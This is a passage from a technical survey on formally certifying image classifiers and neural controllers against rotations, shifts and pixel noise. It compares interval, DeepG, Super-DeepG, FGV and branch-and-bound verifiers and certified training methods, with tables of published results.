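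T − I ≤ false positives ≤ 100 − A − I

Balunović and colleagues tested an MNIST network with shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction. Interval bounds certified 0 percent of the images, DeepG certified 77 percent, and an attack broke 1 percent. Interval bounds therefore gave false positives on between 77 and 99 percent of the images.

The table shows the same calculation for all ten of their main experiments. Each experiment used a network trained for the transformation being tested. All figures are percentages of correctly classified images, and the last column is rounded to whole numbers.

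| Dataset and transformation | Broken by attack | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG | False positives for intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 | 81–93 |
| MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 | 77–99 |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 34–100 |
| MNIST, shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 72.0 | 71–99 |
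| Fashion-MNIST, scaling 20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 | 52–70 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71–96 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shearing 2% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 56.6 | 53–93 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 | 59–61 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 | 54–94 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 54–96 |

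The calculation is valid only if all three rates refer to the same network and images. Each experiment started from 100 test images. For the MNIST rotation, the network classified 98 of them correctly, of which intervals certified 7 and DeepG 86. Cohen and colleagues report the same DeepG result as 86 percent because they count all 100 images. For the CIFAR-10 network with rotation and shearing, the percentages are shares of 72 images. Batten and colleagues report certified rates of 65.0 and 66.0 percent for the same transformation, which cannot be shares of 72 images and so should not be used in this formula.

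The width of each range is the share of images that neither DeepG nor the attack settled. It is between 1 and 18 percentage points in the three experiments with one parameter, and between 22 and 66 in the seven with more. The networks and the sizes of the transformations also differ, but adding parameters loosens DeepG's bounds and makes the attack less likely to find a failure.

The attack drew only 100 random samples per image. The images it broke are real failures, so the upper limit is valid, but a weak attack can leave it much too high. This matters most for the MNIST network with scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness, where the attack broke nothing and DeepG certified 34 percent. The network could be robust on every image or fail on up to two thirds of them. With four parameters, 100 samples are too few to strongly favor the first possibility.

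Cohen and colleagues later certified all 98 images for the MNIST rotation. Intervals therefore gave false positives on exactly 91 of them, or 93 percent, which is the upper limit of the range in the table.

For the CIFAR-10 rotation, DeepG certified 65 of 74 images and the attack broke 8, which left one undecided. Intervals certified 21, so they gave false positives on 44 or 45, depending on whether the undecided image is robust. A better certifier could add at most one image to DeepG's 65, and certifying more would require a different network.

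### Spurious counterexamples

Some verifiers return a counterexample when a proof fails. If the verifier was given an enclosure of the transformed images rather than the exact set, the counterexample may be spurious, meaning that no allowed transformation produces it. This can happen even with a complete verifier, because it is complete only for the set it receives. A separate search for a real counterexample may therefore still be needed.

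In the earlier example of a bright pixel that moves sideways, an exact verifier given the interval box will report the impossible image with two black pixels as a counterexample. Tighter bounds on the network's layers cannot remove this false positive, because the error lies entirely in the box.

The same problem must affect some published results. Batten and colleagues ran the exact verifier VENUS on 50 MNIST images, with enclosures made of either single or double lines and without dividing the parameter range. They count an image as verified if VENUS found a proof and as falsified if it found a counterexample. The rest exceeded the 30-minute limit. The table gives some of their results as percentages of the 50 images.

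| Network and transformation | Verified, single lines | Verified, double lines | Falsified, single lines | Falsified, double lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, shearing | 20 | 26 | 80 | 74 |
| Two layers, rotation 5° | 26 | 28 | 74 | 72 |
| Six layers, shearing | 0 | 0 | 16 | 68 |
| Six layers, rotation 15° | 0 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| Convolutional, rotation 10° | 20 | 48 | 2 | 0 |

For the two-layer network under shearing, VENUS settled every image with either enclosure. It verified 10 images and falsified 40 with single lines, and verified 13 and falsified 37 with double lines. The network and the allowed transformations were the same, so if the double-line bounds are sound, the network is robust on at least 13 images, and at least three of the 40 counterexamples found with single lines were spurious. The coding omission that Durand and colleagues reported could in principle affect the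 soundness of those bounds.

Batten and colleagues say the falsified images have a "valid counter example", but they describe no check that an allowed transformation produces it. Without this check, a counterexample is known to be valid only for the enclosure. Some or all of the remaining 37 could also be spurious, so the 74 percent figure does not measure how often shearing causes a misclassification. The results are conclusive only for the verified images.

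The results for the six-layer network show even more clearly that these counts do not measure robustness. Under shearing, the falsified share rose from 16 to 68 percent when the researchers switched to the tighter double-line enclosure, although the network had not become weaker. VENUS finished more often within the time limit, and its average time per image fell from 1,591 to 778 seconds. Many images thus moved from "no answer" to "counterexample in the enclosure", and both outcomes leave the original property undecided.

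Checking a counterexample takes little work. The linear bounds depend on the transformation parameter, so the verifier's solution includes a value for it. The user transforms the original image with that value and runs the network on the result. If the network misclassifies this image, the weakness is real. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, but a real failure may still exist at another parameter value. Values near the one the verifier returned are a sensible place to search.

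A spurious counterexample from an exact verifier also means that the second step of the procedure has to use a closer input enclosure or a narrower piece of the range. No other change can lead to a proof, because the verifier already treats the layers exactly. If a fast verifier fails and an exact one succeeds with the same enclosure, the fast verifier's approximation of the layers was too loose. If the exact verifier runs out of time, the source of the looseness remains unknown.

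### Failures that could be either kind

Often nobody has looked for real failures, so a low certified rate may reflect either false positives or a real weakness. Yuan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a dashcam picture. They used a generative model to add rain or fog to 500 pictures. A number between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the weather, and they tested ranges up to 0.2 (light), 0.5 (medium) and 0.8 (heavy). The property holds if the network keeps its steering decision over the whole range.

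| Weather | Certified, light (percent) | Certified, medium (percent) | Certified, heavy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Fog | 96.2 | 75.2 | 61.7 |

The verifier, AI2, is incomplete but fast enough for pictures of 256 by 128 pixels. Under heavy fog, it failed to certify 38 percent of the pictures. Yuan and colleagues say that these failures may come from real changes in the steering decision or from AI2's overapproximation of the layers. Their method represents the changing weather as a straight line segment at the input of the generative model, so the input description adds no impossible images. But AI2 has to carry the segment through both the generative model and the steering network, and it can lose precision in both.

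The decline from light to heavy weather fits both explanations. A longer segment includes more difficult pictures, but it also leaves more neurons undecided, which loosens the bounds. The comparison between rain and fog is uncertain for the same reason. Yuan and colleagues suggest that fog is more likely to change the network's decisions because it hides details such as the stripes on the road. This is plausible, but the bounds may also be looser for the fog model. Durand and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling their results for a runway classifier "practical vulnerabilities", although part of their evidence is low certified rates.

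A search would be easy here because the weather has only one parameter. Roughly 190 pictures had no certificate under heavy fog. Testing each one at every strength from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.001 would take about 150,000 runs of the generative model and the steering network. Any picture whose steering decision changed would be a confirmed weakness. The others would probably be false positives, but they would remain undecided until a tighter method proved them robust.

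## Splitting the problem into smaller pieces

A certifier that fails on the whole range from −30 to 30 degrees may still succeed on each one-degree interval within it. Input splitting divides the range of the transformation parameter into pieces and certifies each one separately. If every piece has a proof, so does the whole range, because the smallest margin over the range must occur in one of the pieces. Splitting reduces the overapproximation in both the input enclosure and the network's layers, but the number of pieces can become enormous.

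### Why short ranges give tighter bounds

A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so linear bounds can fit it closely. For example, when t ranges from 0 to 1, the best linear bounds for the pixel curve t(1 − t) are 0.25 apart, the same as the best interval bounds. When t ranges from 0 to 0.1, the curve rises from 0 to 0.09, so interval bounds have to be 0.09 apart. But the curve lies at most 0.0025 above the straight line between its endpoints, so two parallel lines 0.0025 apart enclose it.

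If M is the largest second derivative of a smooth curve, in absolute value, and w is the width of the piece, the curve strays from the line between its endpoints by at most

M·w² / 8

Halving the piece therefore reduces this limit to a quarter but only about halves the width of an interval on a steadily rising or falling curve, so splitting tightens linear bounds much more than intervals.

At a kink, the gap between the lines shrinks only in proportion to w, but splitting also reduces the share of pieces that contain a kink. A point 13 pixels from the centre of an MNIST image crosses a cell border roughly every 3 to 4 degrees, so a 6-degree piece of its pixel curve usually contains at least one possible kink, while most 1-degree pieces contain none.

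A smaller input enclosure narrows the range of values each neuron can receive. Some undecided ReLUs then become always positive or always zero, so the verifier can treat them exactly. For a ReLU that stays undecided, the narrower range makes the triangle relaxation smaller.

### Cutting the toy network in two

None of the four relaxations could prove the toy network m = 0.1 + ReLU(z + 0.5) − ReLU(z) robust for z between −1 and 1. Splitting the range at z = 0 lets two of them, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation, prove this.

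- For z between −1 and 0, the second ReLU is always zero, so m = 0.1 + ReLU(z + 0.5). A ReLU is never negative, so m ≥ 0.1.
- For z between 0 and 1, both ReLUs equal their inputs, so m = 0.1 + (z + 0.5) − z = 0.6.

Both bounds are exact, and the lower of them, 0.1, is the true smallest margin.

The other two relaxations need one more cut. Intervals fail on the right half because they combine the smallest output of the first ReLU, 0.5, with the largest output of the second, 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin. On a piece of width w in that half, the bound is 0.6 − w, so two pieces of width 0.5 suffice. Zonotopes fail on the left half because their lower line for the first ReLU falls to −0.25 at z = −1, which gives a bound of −0.15. Another cut at z = −0.5 removes the error.

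The position of the cut also matters. With a single cut at z = 0.5, the triangle relaxation gives about −0.07 on the left piece, and the proof still fails.

### Piece size and the certified rate

Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on real images by running Super-DeepG on an MNIST network for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. They varied the width of the pieces, the number of sampled angles used to fit each line, and the number of cells used to bound that line's largest violation.

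| Piece width | Samples | Cells | Certified (percent of all images) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 86 | 1.14 |
| 6° | 10 | 14,500 | 86 | 0.13 |
| 1° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 98 | 8.54 |
| 1° | 10 | 250 | 98 | 0.40 |

The network classifies 98 percent of the unrotated images correctly, so no certifier could certify more than 98 percent. Super-DeepG failed to certify 12 of the correctly classified images with 6-degree pieces but certified all 12 with narrower pieces, so those failures were false positives.

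With 6-degree pieces, Cohen and colleagues saw no major improvement beyond 10 samples, and raising the number of cells from 250 to 25,000 brought only marginal gains. More samples and finer cells bring the lines closer to the best possible straight-line bounds, but they can't make the curve any straighter or change how the verifier bounds the layers. The last row of the table shows that splitting doesn't have to add time overall. Sixty narrow pieces with coarse settings took about a third as long as ten wide pieces with the finest settings, and certified 12 more images.

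Intervals need far narrower pieces. On the same network, FGV certified nothing with pieces of 0.25 degrees, 58 percent with 0.025 degrees and 70 percent with 0.0025 degrees. Narrowing the pieces to 0.00025 degrees left the rate at 70 percent and increased the time per image from 2.8 to 28 seconds.

Cohen and colleagues used pieces of equal width, but a certifier could also start with wide pieces and divide only those that fail. If one of ten 6-degree pieces fails and the program cuts it into six, the image takes 16 verifier calls, compared with 60 if every piece were 1 degree wide. This saves the most calls when the network's margin is small only near a few angles.

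### How the cost grows

With k pieces for each of d parameters, the certifier has to cover every combination, which takes

kᵈ

verifier calls. The table gives the number of calls for three levels of fineness. Ten and 60 pieces correspond to widths of 6 degrees and 1 degree over a 60-degree range. FGV's pieces of 0.0002 degrees over a 20-degree range make 100,000.

| Pieces per parameter | One parameter | Two parameters | Four parameters |
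|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 12,960,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |

Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds for its 60 one-degree pieces. At the same speed per piece, four parameters split into 60 pieces each would take 24 hours for one small image. The actual time would be longer, because computing each enclosure also takes more work with more parameters. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, FGV took about a second to check 100,000 pieces on a network trained for it. At that rate, with 100,000 pieces per parameter, two parameters would take more than a day and four would take more than 30 million years.

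Experiments with several parameters therefore use few pieces. For CIFAR-10 images that are both rotated and sheared, Batten and colleagues halved both ranges, giving four subproblems. Cohen and colleagues divided shifts of up to one pixel into ten pieces in each direction, or 100 in all. The computation that splitting requires helps to explain why DeepG left many more images undecided when a transformation had three or four parameters.

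### Getting more out of each verifier call

Mohapatra and colleagues met this problem even with one parameter. Their tool, Semantify-NN, bounds the rotation one operation at a time, and they estimate that it would need about 40,000 pieces to get good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Separate runs for that many pieces, which they call explicit splitting, would take too long. They therefore added implicit splitting, which handles many small parts of a piece in a single pass:

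1. Divide the piece into small parts.
2. For each neuron in a layer, compute the range of its input separately for every part.
3. Merge these ranges into one interval per neuron, and choose one set of linear bounds that is valid on it.
4. Use the same linear bounds for all parts, and continue with the next layer.

Building the linear bounds for each layer takes the most computation, and the program now does this once per piece instead of once per part. But the merging in step 3 loses some of the benefit. If a ReLU is always zero in one part and always positive in another, its merged range includes both cases and the ReLU remains undecided. In the toy network, an implicit cut at z = 0 does not help, because the merged input range of the second ReLU is again −1 to 1. For rotations, implicit splitting helps mainly in the added layers that rotate the image, where straight lines over a whole piece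 fit the blending weights badly.

Mohapatra and colleagues tested combinations of explicit and implicit splitting on ten images and one MNIST network. The table shows the average maximum rotation, in degrees, that they could certify for an image.

| Width of each explicit piece | 1 implicit part | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 0.27 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| 0.5° | 0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
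| 1° | 0 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 50.2 |
| 2° | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 3° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |

Splitting each half-degree piece into 10 implicit parts raised the certified rotation from zero to 50 degrees, with about 100 passes per image. Wider pieces needed more implicit parts, and for some widths the extra parts stopped helping. With 1.5-degree pieces, for example, the certified rotation was 40 degrees with either 10 or 20 parts. Based on their theorem about averages, Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that this happens because implicit splitting still checks each piece in a single pass. A proof for the piece would therefore also have to cover every weighted average of its rotated images, and the network may misclassify some of those averages.

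Colour changes need much less splitting because they are closer to linear. On one CIFAR-10 network, Semantify-NN certified an average hue change of 21 degrees, and explicitly splitting the problem into a few pieces raised this to 58 degrees. A search found the first misclassification at about 87 degrees.

Batten and colleagues would rather add lines to the input enclosure than split the range, because a single verifier call is then enough.

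Batten and colleagues' method certifies more images with the same number of pieces. On the MNIST rotation with ten pieces, it certified 91 of the 98 correctly classified images, compared with 86 for Super-DeepG. The exact verifier accounts for three of the five extra images and the second line for two. But Super-DeepG certified all 98 once it had 60 pieces, and it took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 28.3 for Batten and colleagues' method. Cohen and colleagues could not run Batten and colleagues' program and took its time from the published results. The two times were measured on different hardware, a 28-core processor for Batten and colleagues' method and a GPU for Super-DeepG.

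Whether to use one verifier call or many depends on how long each call takes. Batten and colleagues' exact verifier needed an average of 17 minutes per image for a convolutional MNIST network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, without splitting the range. Sixty calls of that length would take most of a day, although narrower pieces would probably make each call faster. The later Super-DeepG bounds and verifies a 1-degree MNIST piece in about 7 milliseconds, which makes many calls the better choice for one parameter and a small network. With four parameters, the case for a single call is stronger again, because splitting requires too many calls even when each is fast. A wide range needs some splitting in either case, because any convex enclosure of the rotated images also contains their averages, however many lines it uses.

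### Branch and bound inside the network

Splitting the inputs is infeasible for pixel noise, because halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Verifiers therefore often split on neurons instead. They split an undecided ReLU into two cases, one where its input is at least zero and it outputs that input, and one where its input is at most zero and it outputs zero. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case.

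*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how current verifiers combine such splits with fast linear bounds. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It repeatedly takes one off the list and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is settled. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the search ends. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem in two and adds both parts to the list. The property is proved when the list is empty. A GPU can bound many subproblems at once.

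A fast bounding pass treats each neuron separately and does not automatically use the condition that a split adds. DeepPoly's bound for the toy network, 0.1 + 0.5z, illustrates this. Its lowest value is −0.4, at z = −1. Splitting on the second ReLU creates a case with z ≥ 0, which excludes that point, but a pass over the original input range would still include it. The method β-CROWN solves this by subtracting a penalty β·z, where β is zero or positive:

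m ≥ 0.1 + 0.5z − β·z

Since z is not negative in this case, the penalty can only lower the bound, so the bound stays sound. With β = 0.5, the terms in z cancel and the bound is 0.1 everywhere. The program uses gradient methods to search for good values of both β and the slopes α of the lower lines. In practice, the split also replaces the second ReLU with its exact value, z, which raises the bound in this small example to 0.6.

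The choice of neuron largely determines how long the search takes, because n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for n = 30. A fast rule called BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. A more thorough rule, FSB, uses these estimates only to shortlist neurons, then computes the bounds that each candidate split would give. The default in α,β-CROWN, the competition winner built on α-CROWN, is a version of FSB with an adjustable shortlist.

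GenBaB, which α,β-CROWN includes, can split activations such as the sigmoid, which don't consist of two linear pieces as ReLU does. It divides the activation's input range at a point and fits new linear bounds on each side. To choose where to split, it estimates how much splitting each candidate neuron would improve the result by propagating the linear bounds from that neuron directly back to the input.

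### What branch and bound makes complete

Branching on neurons can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks. It produces finitely many cases, and once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear, so a linear program can find the exact smallest margin on a set with linear bounds. A sigmoid stays curved however many times its range is split. More splits bring the bounds closer to the true margin, so a proof can succeed when the smallest margin is above zero, but the search may never end if the margin is exactly zero. PyRAT's developers claim completeness for their verifier, which also entered the competition, only on ReLU networks.

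Branching on neurons leaves the input enclosure unchanged, so for rotations the search may still end in a spurious counterexample. Splitting the rotation angle also shrinks the enclosure, and as the pieces narrow, both interval and linear bounds approach the true pixel values and the true margin. In exact arithmetic, enough pieces will prove any image whose smallest margin is above zero. If the margin is below zero at some angle, it is also below zero at nearby angles, and testing the middle of every piece will eventually find one of them. Only a smallest margin of exactly zero could keep the search going forever. On a real computer, rounding and running time limit the search much sooner, and FGV's certified rate stopped rising well before it reached the share of images that are robust.

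A certifier can combine the two kinds of splitting by dividing the angle until the enclosure is tight, then branching on neurons in the pieces it still can't certify. Branching on neurons is most useful when the looseness comes from the layers. If it comes from the enclosure, dividing the angle further is more useful.

### The 2025 competition

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the results of seven programs on 25 sets of problems. The top four all use some form of splitting:

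| Place | Program | How it splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Inputs, ReLUs and other non-linear functions |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Neuron cases, with a search adapted from logic solvers that learns from failed combinations |
| 3 | PyRAT | Inputs for small problems, ReLUs for larger networks |
| 4 | CORA | Inputs and neurons at the same time |

That year, α,β-CROWN added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on the rest. Its developers say this more than halved the running time when they verified the stability of neural network controllers.

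The ranking gives little direct evidence about rotations. Most of the image problems use pixel noise. One set tests robustness to shearing, but a generative model produces the sheared MNIST digits, so a proof covers the images that model can generate. Another set, MetaRoom, covers very small camera movements in indoor scenes. The score also adds up proofs and counterexamples found within a time limit, often about 100 seconds per problem, so it measures how many problems a program settles rather than how many robust images it certifies.

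Two of the problem sets test the splitting programs. Every problem in SoundnessBench has a counterexample that is hard to find, so a program that reports a proof probably contains a bug. ReluSplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more undecided neurons. This doesn't change whether the property holds but makes it harder to prove, which is the opposite of what the rewiring did for the toy network.

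### Splitting when errors build up over time

Akinwande and colleagues extended branch and bound to feedback systems, in which a neural network controls a vehicle or other machine and each action changes the network's next input. The aim is to prove that the system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states. Overapproximation builds up from one time step to the next, much as it does from layer to layer in an image classifier, and an inconclusive result does not mean the system is unsafe.

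Their program, CLIPPER, can split on neurons, on the starting state, or on the state at any later step. It computes how strongly the final bound depends on each split and chooses the one with the largest effect. CLIPPER produced results for ten of 12 standard problems, and the next best program, CORA, produced results for eight. Six of CLIPPER's ten results were proofs. In the other four problems the property is false, and the researchers counted these as solved if the program could compute bounds on the states the system can reach. No program solved the remaining two problems, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre.

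The researchers also compared splitting only the starting state with splitting later states too, allowing up to 96 subproblems in both cases. Splitting later states too made the volume enclosing the final states 27 percent smaller on one system and took 25 percent longer. On another, the volume was 40 percent smaller and the run took 15 percent longer. CORA was still faster than CLIPPER on three of the problems. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER encloses the states at each step in a box, which fits badly when the set of states rotates, so CLIPPER needs more splits to compensate.

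## Training networks that are easier to certify

Tighter enclosures and finer splits leave the network unchanged, but rewiring the toy network also removed a false positive, without changing the function it computes. Nobody can rewire a large image classifier by hand, but training can move its weights towards values for which loose bounds are enough to certify it.

### Training on worst-case bounds

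Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network favours a wrong class. With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is

log(1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13. Certified training puts the certifier's lower bound on the margin into the same formula. If that bound is −1, the loss is 1.31, even if the network classifies every rotation of the image correctly. A false positive therefore raises the loss as a real error would, and training adjusts the network to remove it.

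Training can make a network easier to certify by raising the true margin or by tightening the bound. For example, large weights whose effects cancel out still loosen interval bounds, and training on those bounds discourages such weights.

Adversarial training instead runs an attack on each training image and uses the loss at the worst input the attack finds. The true worst-case loss is at least this high and at most the loss computed from a certifier's bounds.

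Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, but they work better in training than tighter ones. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to interval bounds being smoother than tighter ones. DeepPoly's bounds, for example, can jump when a tiny change in a weight changes which lower line its area rule gives. These jumps make it hard to improve the weights step by step.

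### Certified training for rotations

Yang and colleagues built their fast verifier, FGV, for a training method they call Certified Geometric Training (CGT), which needs a new enclosure at every step. Ideally, the loss would cover every piece of the angle range, but with the 0.001-degree pieces they used in training for CIFAR-10 rotations, that would mean 20,000 pieces per image. CGT instead draws a random angle θ for each batch and encloses only the rotations within a small distance ν of it. The loss is

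κ · (loss on the image rotated by θ) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss on rotations from θ − ν to θ + ν)

The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training while ν grows from zero, which helps training converge. Over many batches, the random angles cover the whole range. This coverage alone guarantees nothing, so FGV still has to check every piece for every test image after training.

Yang and colleagues compared their networks with those of Balunović and colleagues, who had used adversarial training and certified with DeepG. The table gives percentages of all test images, of which there were 10,000 for FGV and 100 for DeepG, which is much slower.

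| Dataset and transformation | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, CGT | Certified, adversarial training with DeepG | Certified, CGT with FGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86 | 94.2 |
| MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 77 | 89.8 |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation, contrast, brightness | 99.3 | 99.1 | 34 | 92.6 |
| MNIST, the same four with shearing | 99.2 | 99.1 | 72 | 96.3 |
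| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 71.2 | 80.5 | 65 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 68.5 | 70.1 | 39 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling, rotation, contrast, brightness | 73.2 | 71.3 | 43 | 42.3 |

On MNIST, the certified rate rose by 8 to 59 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it rose clearly in only one of the three tests. FGV was between 60 and 42,600 times faster than DeepG.

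A higher rate in this table can reflect fewer false positives rather than a more robust network. For the MNIST rotation, for example, Super-DeepG certified 98 percent on the adversarially trained network, so the increase from 86 to 94 percent reflects fewer false positives.

Yang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks in other ways and certified all of them with FGV for rotations of up to 10 degrees. Augmentation means training on randomly rotated images.

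| Training | Accuracy (percent) | Certified (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 83.7 | 0.04 |
| Augmentation and adversarial training | 76.7 | 38.8 |
| Augmentation and interval bounds on noise balls | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| CGT | 80.5 | 63.2 |

CGT lowered accuracy by 3 points compared with augmentation alone, while training on noise balls lowered it by more than 21. The size of the sets probably explains much of this difference. In the CIFAR-10 images that Cohen and colleagues used, no pixel value changes faster than about 22 per radian, so a rotation of 0.001 degrees changes it by at most 0.0004. The noise balls had a radius of 2/255, about 20 times as much, so the network had to be stable on many images that no rotation produces.

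The distance ν controls the trade-off between the certified rate and accuracy. For CIFAR-10 images with rotation and shearing, increasing ν raised the certified rate from 45.6 to 51.7 percent and lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 69.8 percent. Increasing ν beyond that point lowered both.

### Steering a car

Yang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a steering angle from a driving picture, using a dataset from the online school Udacity. The network outputs an angle rather than a class, so FGV bounds the range of angles the network can predict when the picture rotates by up to 2 degrees in either direction. The training loss penalises the distance from each end of this range to the correct angle.

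The certified error in the table is the average error of the lower ends or of the upper ends, whichever is larger. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is a standard way to stop a network from memorising its training data.

| Training | Average error | Certified error | Average width of the certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
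| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

CGT made the network more accurate than augmentation alone did, and Yang and colleagues think that training on bounds also limited memorisation. Dropout, the best alternative, was half a degree more accurate than CGT.

For the two networks trained without CGT, FGV computed a range of possible steering angles so wide that it ruled out almost none, but almost all of that width may come from the looseness of the interval bounds.

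### Matching the network to the certifier

Before CGT, Balunović and colleagues compared six ways to train the same MNIST network for shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction. One method, DiffAI, trains on bounds for noise balls. The last three columns give percentages of the correctly classified images.

| Training | Accuracy (percent) | Broken by attack | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
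|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Augmentation | 99.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
| Adversarial | 98.9 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| DiffAI | 98.4 | 51.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| Adversarial and augmentation | 99.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 66.0 |

Augmentation alone made the network far more robust, but DeepG still left about half the images undecided. Adding adversarial training against pixel noise raised the certified rate to 77 percent. Balunović and colleagues had expected this to help because the extra images in an enclosure resemble shifted images with some noise added.

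The best training method depends on the certifier. DeepG certified more images after adversarial training than after DiffAI, while intervals certified 42 percent after DiffAI and none after adversarial training. By the bracketing formula, intervals gave false positives on 24 to 52 percent of images for the DiffAI network and 77 to 99 percent for the adversarially trained one. But the attack succeeded on 6 percent of images for the DiffAI network and 1 percent for the other, so the DiffAI network was probably less robust, even though it was easier to certify with intervals.

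The same researchers found a much larger drop in accuracy on two CIFAR-10 networks with residual connections, which let values skip layers. They certified these networks against rotations of up to 2 degrees.

| Network and training | Accuracy (percent) | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny, adversarial | 83.8 | 1.3 | 91.1 |
| ResNet-18, DiffAI | 40.2 | 77.8 | 82.2 |

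The certified rates are again shares of the correctly classified images, so they leave out the images each network misclassified. Multiplying the rates by the accuracies gives a rough certified share of all images. With DeepG, this share is about 76 percent for ResNet-Tiny and 33 percent for ResNet-18. DiffAI training made intervals almost as good as DeepG, but the trained network misclassified most of the unrotated images.

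FGV depends just as heavily on training. On an adversarially trained network, its limit for CIFAR-10 rotations was 23 percent, compared with 65 percent for Super-DeepG. On two other adversarially trained networks, Cohen and colleagues found FGV limits of 24 percent for scaling and 23 percent for shearing, compared with 75 and 69 percent for Super-DeepG. On five CGT networks, the two tools' rates were within one percentage point of each other. However, Cohen and colleagues had chosen Super-DeepG's pieces to match FGV's rates, so Super-DeepG might certify more with narrower pieces.

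A low certified rate can therefore result from a poor match between the certifier and the network as much as from a lack of robustness. Someone who saw only FGV's 23 percent would badly underestimate how robust that CIFAR-10 network is.

### The price in accuracy

A proof of robustness is of little use if the network misclassifies too many images to begin with. On TinyImageNet, the CGT networks classified only 26 to 27 percent of the images correctly. FGV certified 18 percent of all images for shearing of up to 2 percent, 15 percent for scaling of up to 2 percent, and 13 percent for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

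The TinyImageNet network on which Cohen and colleagues tested Super-DeepG had no geometric training and classified 59 percent of the images correctly. For the same three transformations, Super-DeepG certified 48, 36 and 18 percent. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ and Cohen and colleagues used only 100 images, so the small lead for rotation is uncertain. Still, it suggests that fast, tight bounds can make some of the sacrifice in accuracy unnecessary.

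Recent work on training itself has concentrated on pixel noise. Many newer methods combine an attack with interval bounds:

(1 − α) · (loss at the attacked image) + α · (worst-case loss from interval bounds)

The combined loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, but this doesn't affect soundness because a verifier checks the finished network separately. The weight α can be very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, accuracy rose, while the certified rate rose at first and then dropped sharply.

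Melis and colleagues also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose class probabilities the new network learns to copy. De Palma uses the same kind of teacher, but the new network learns to copy the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 as percentages of all images tested. The networks reported by Ladner and colleagues use the combined loss without a teacher.

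| Noise radius | Training | Reported by | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Interval bounds | Melis and colleagues | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| 2/255 | Combined, with a teacher | Melis and colleagues | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| 2/255 | Combined | Ladner and colleagues | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| 2/255 | Adversarial (the teacher) | De Palma | 88.2 | 1.2 |
| 8/255 | Interval bounds | Melis and colleagues | 48.5 | 35.3 |
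| 8/255 | Combined, with a teacher | Melis and colleagues | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| 8/255 | Combined | Ladner and colleagues | 57.2 | 35.5 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (the teacher) | De Palma | 78.2 | 0.0 |

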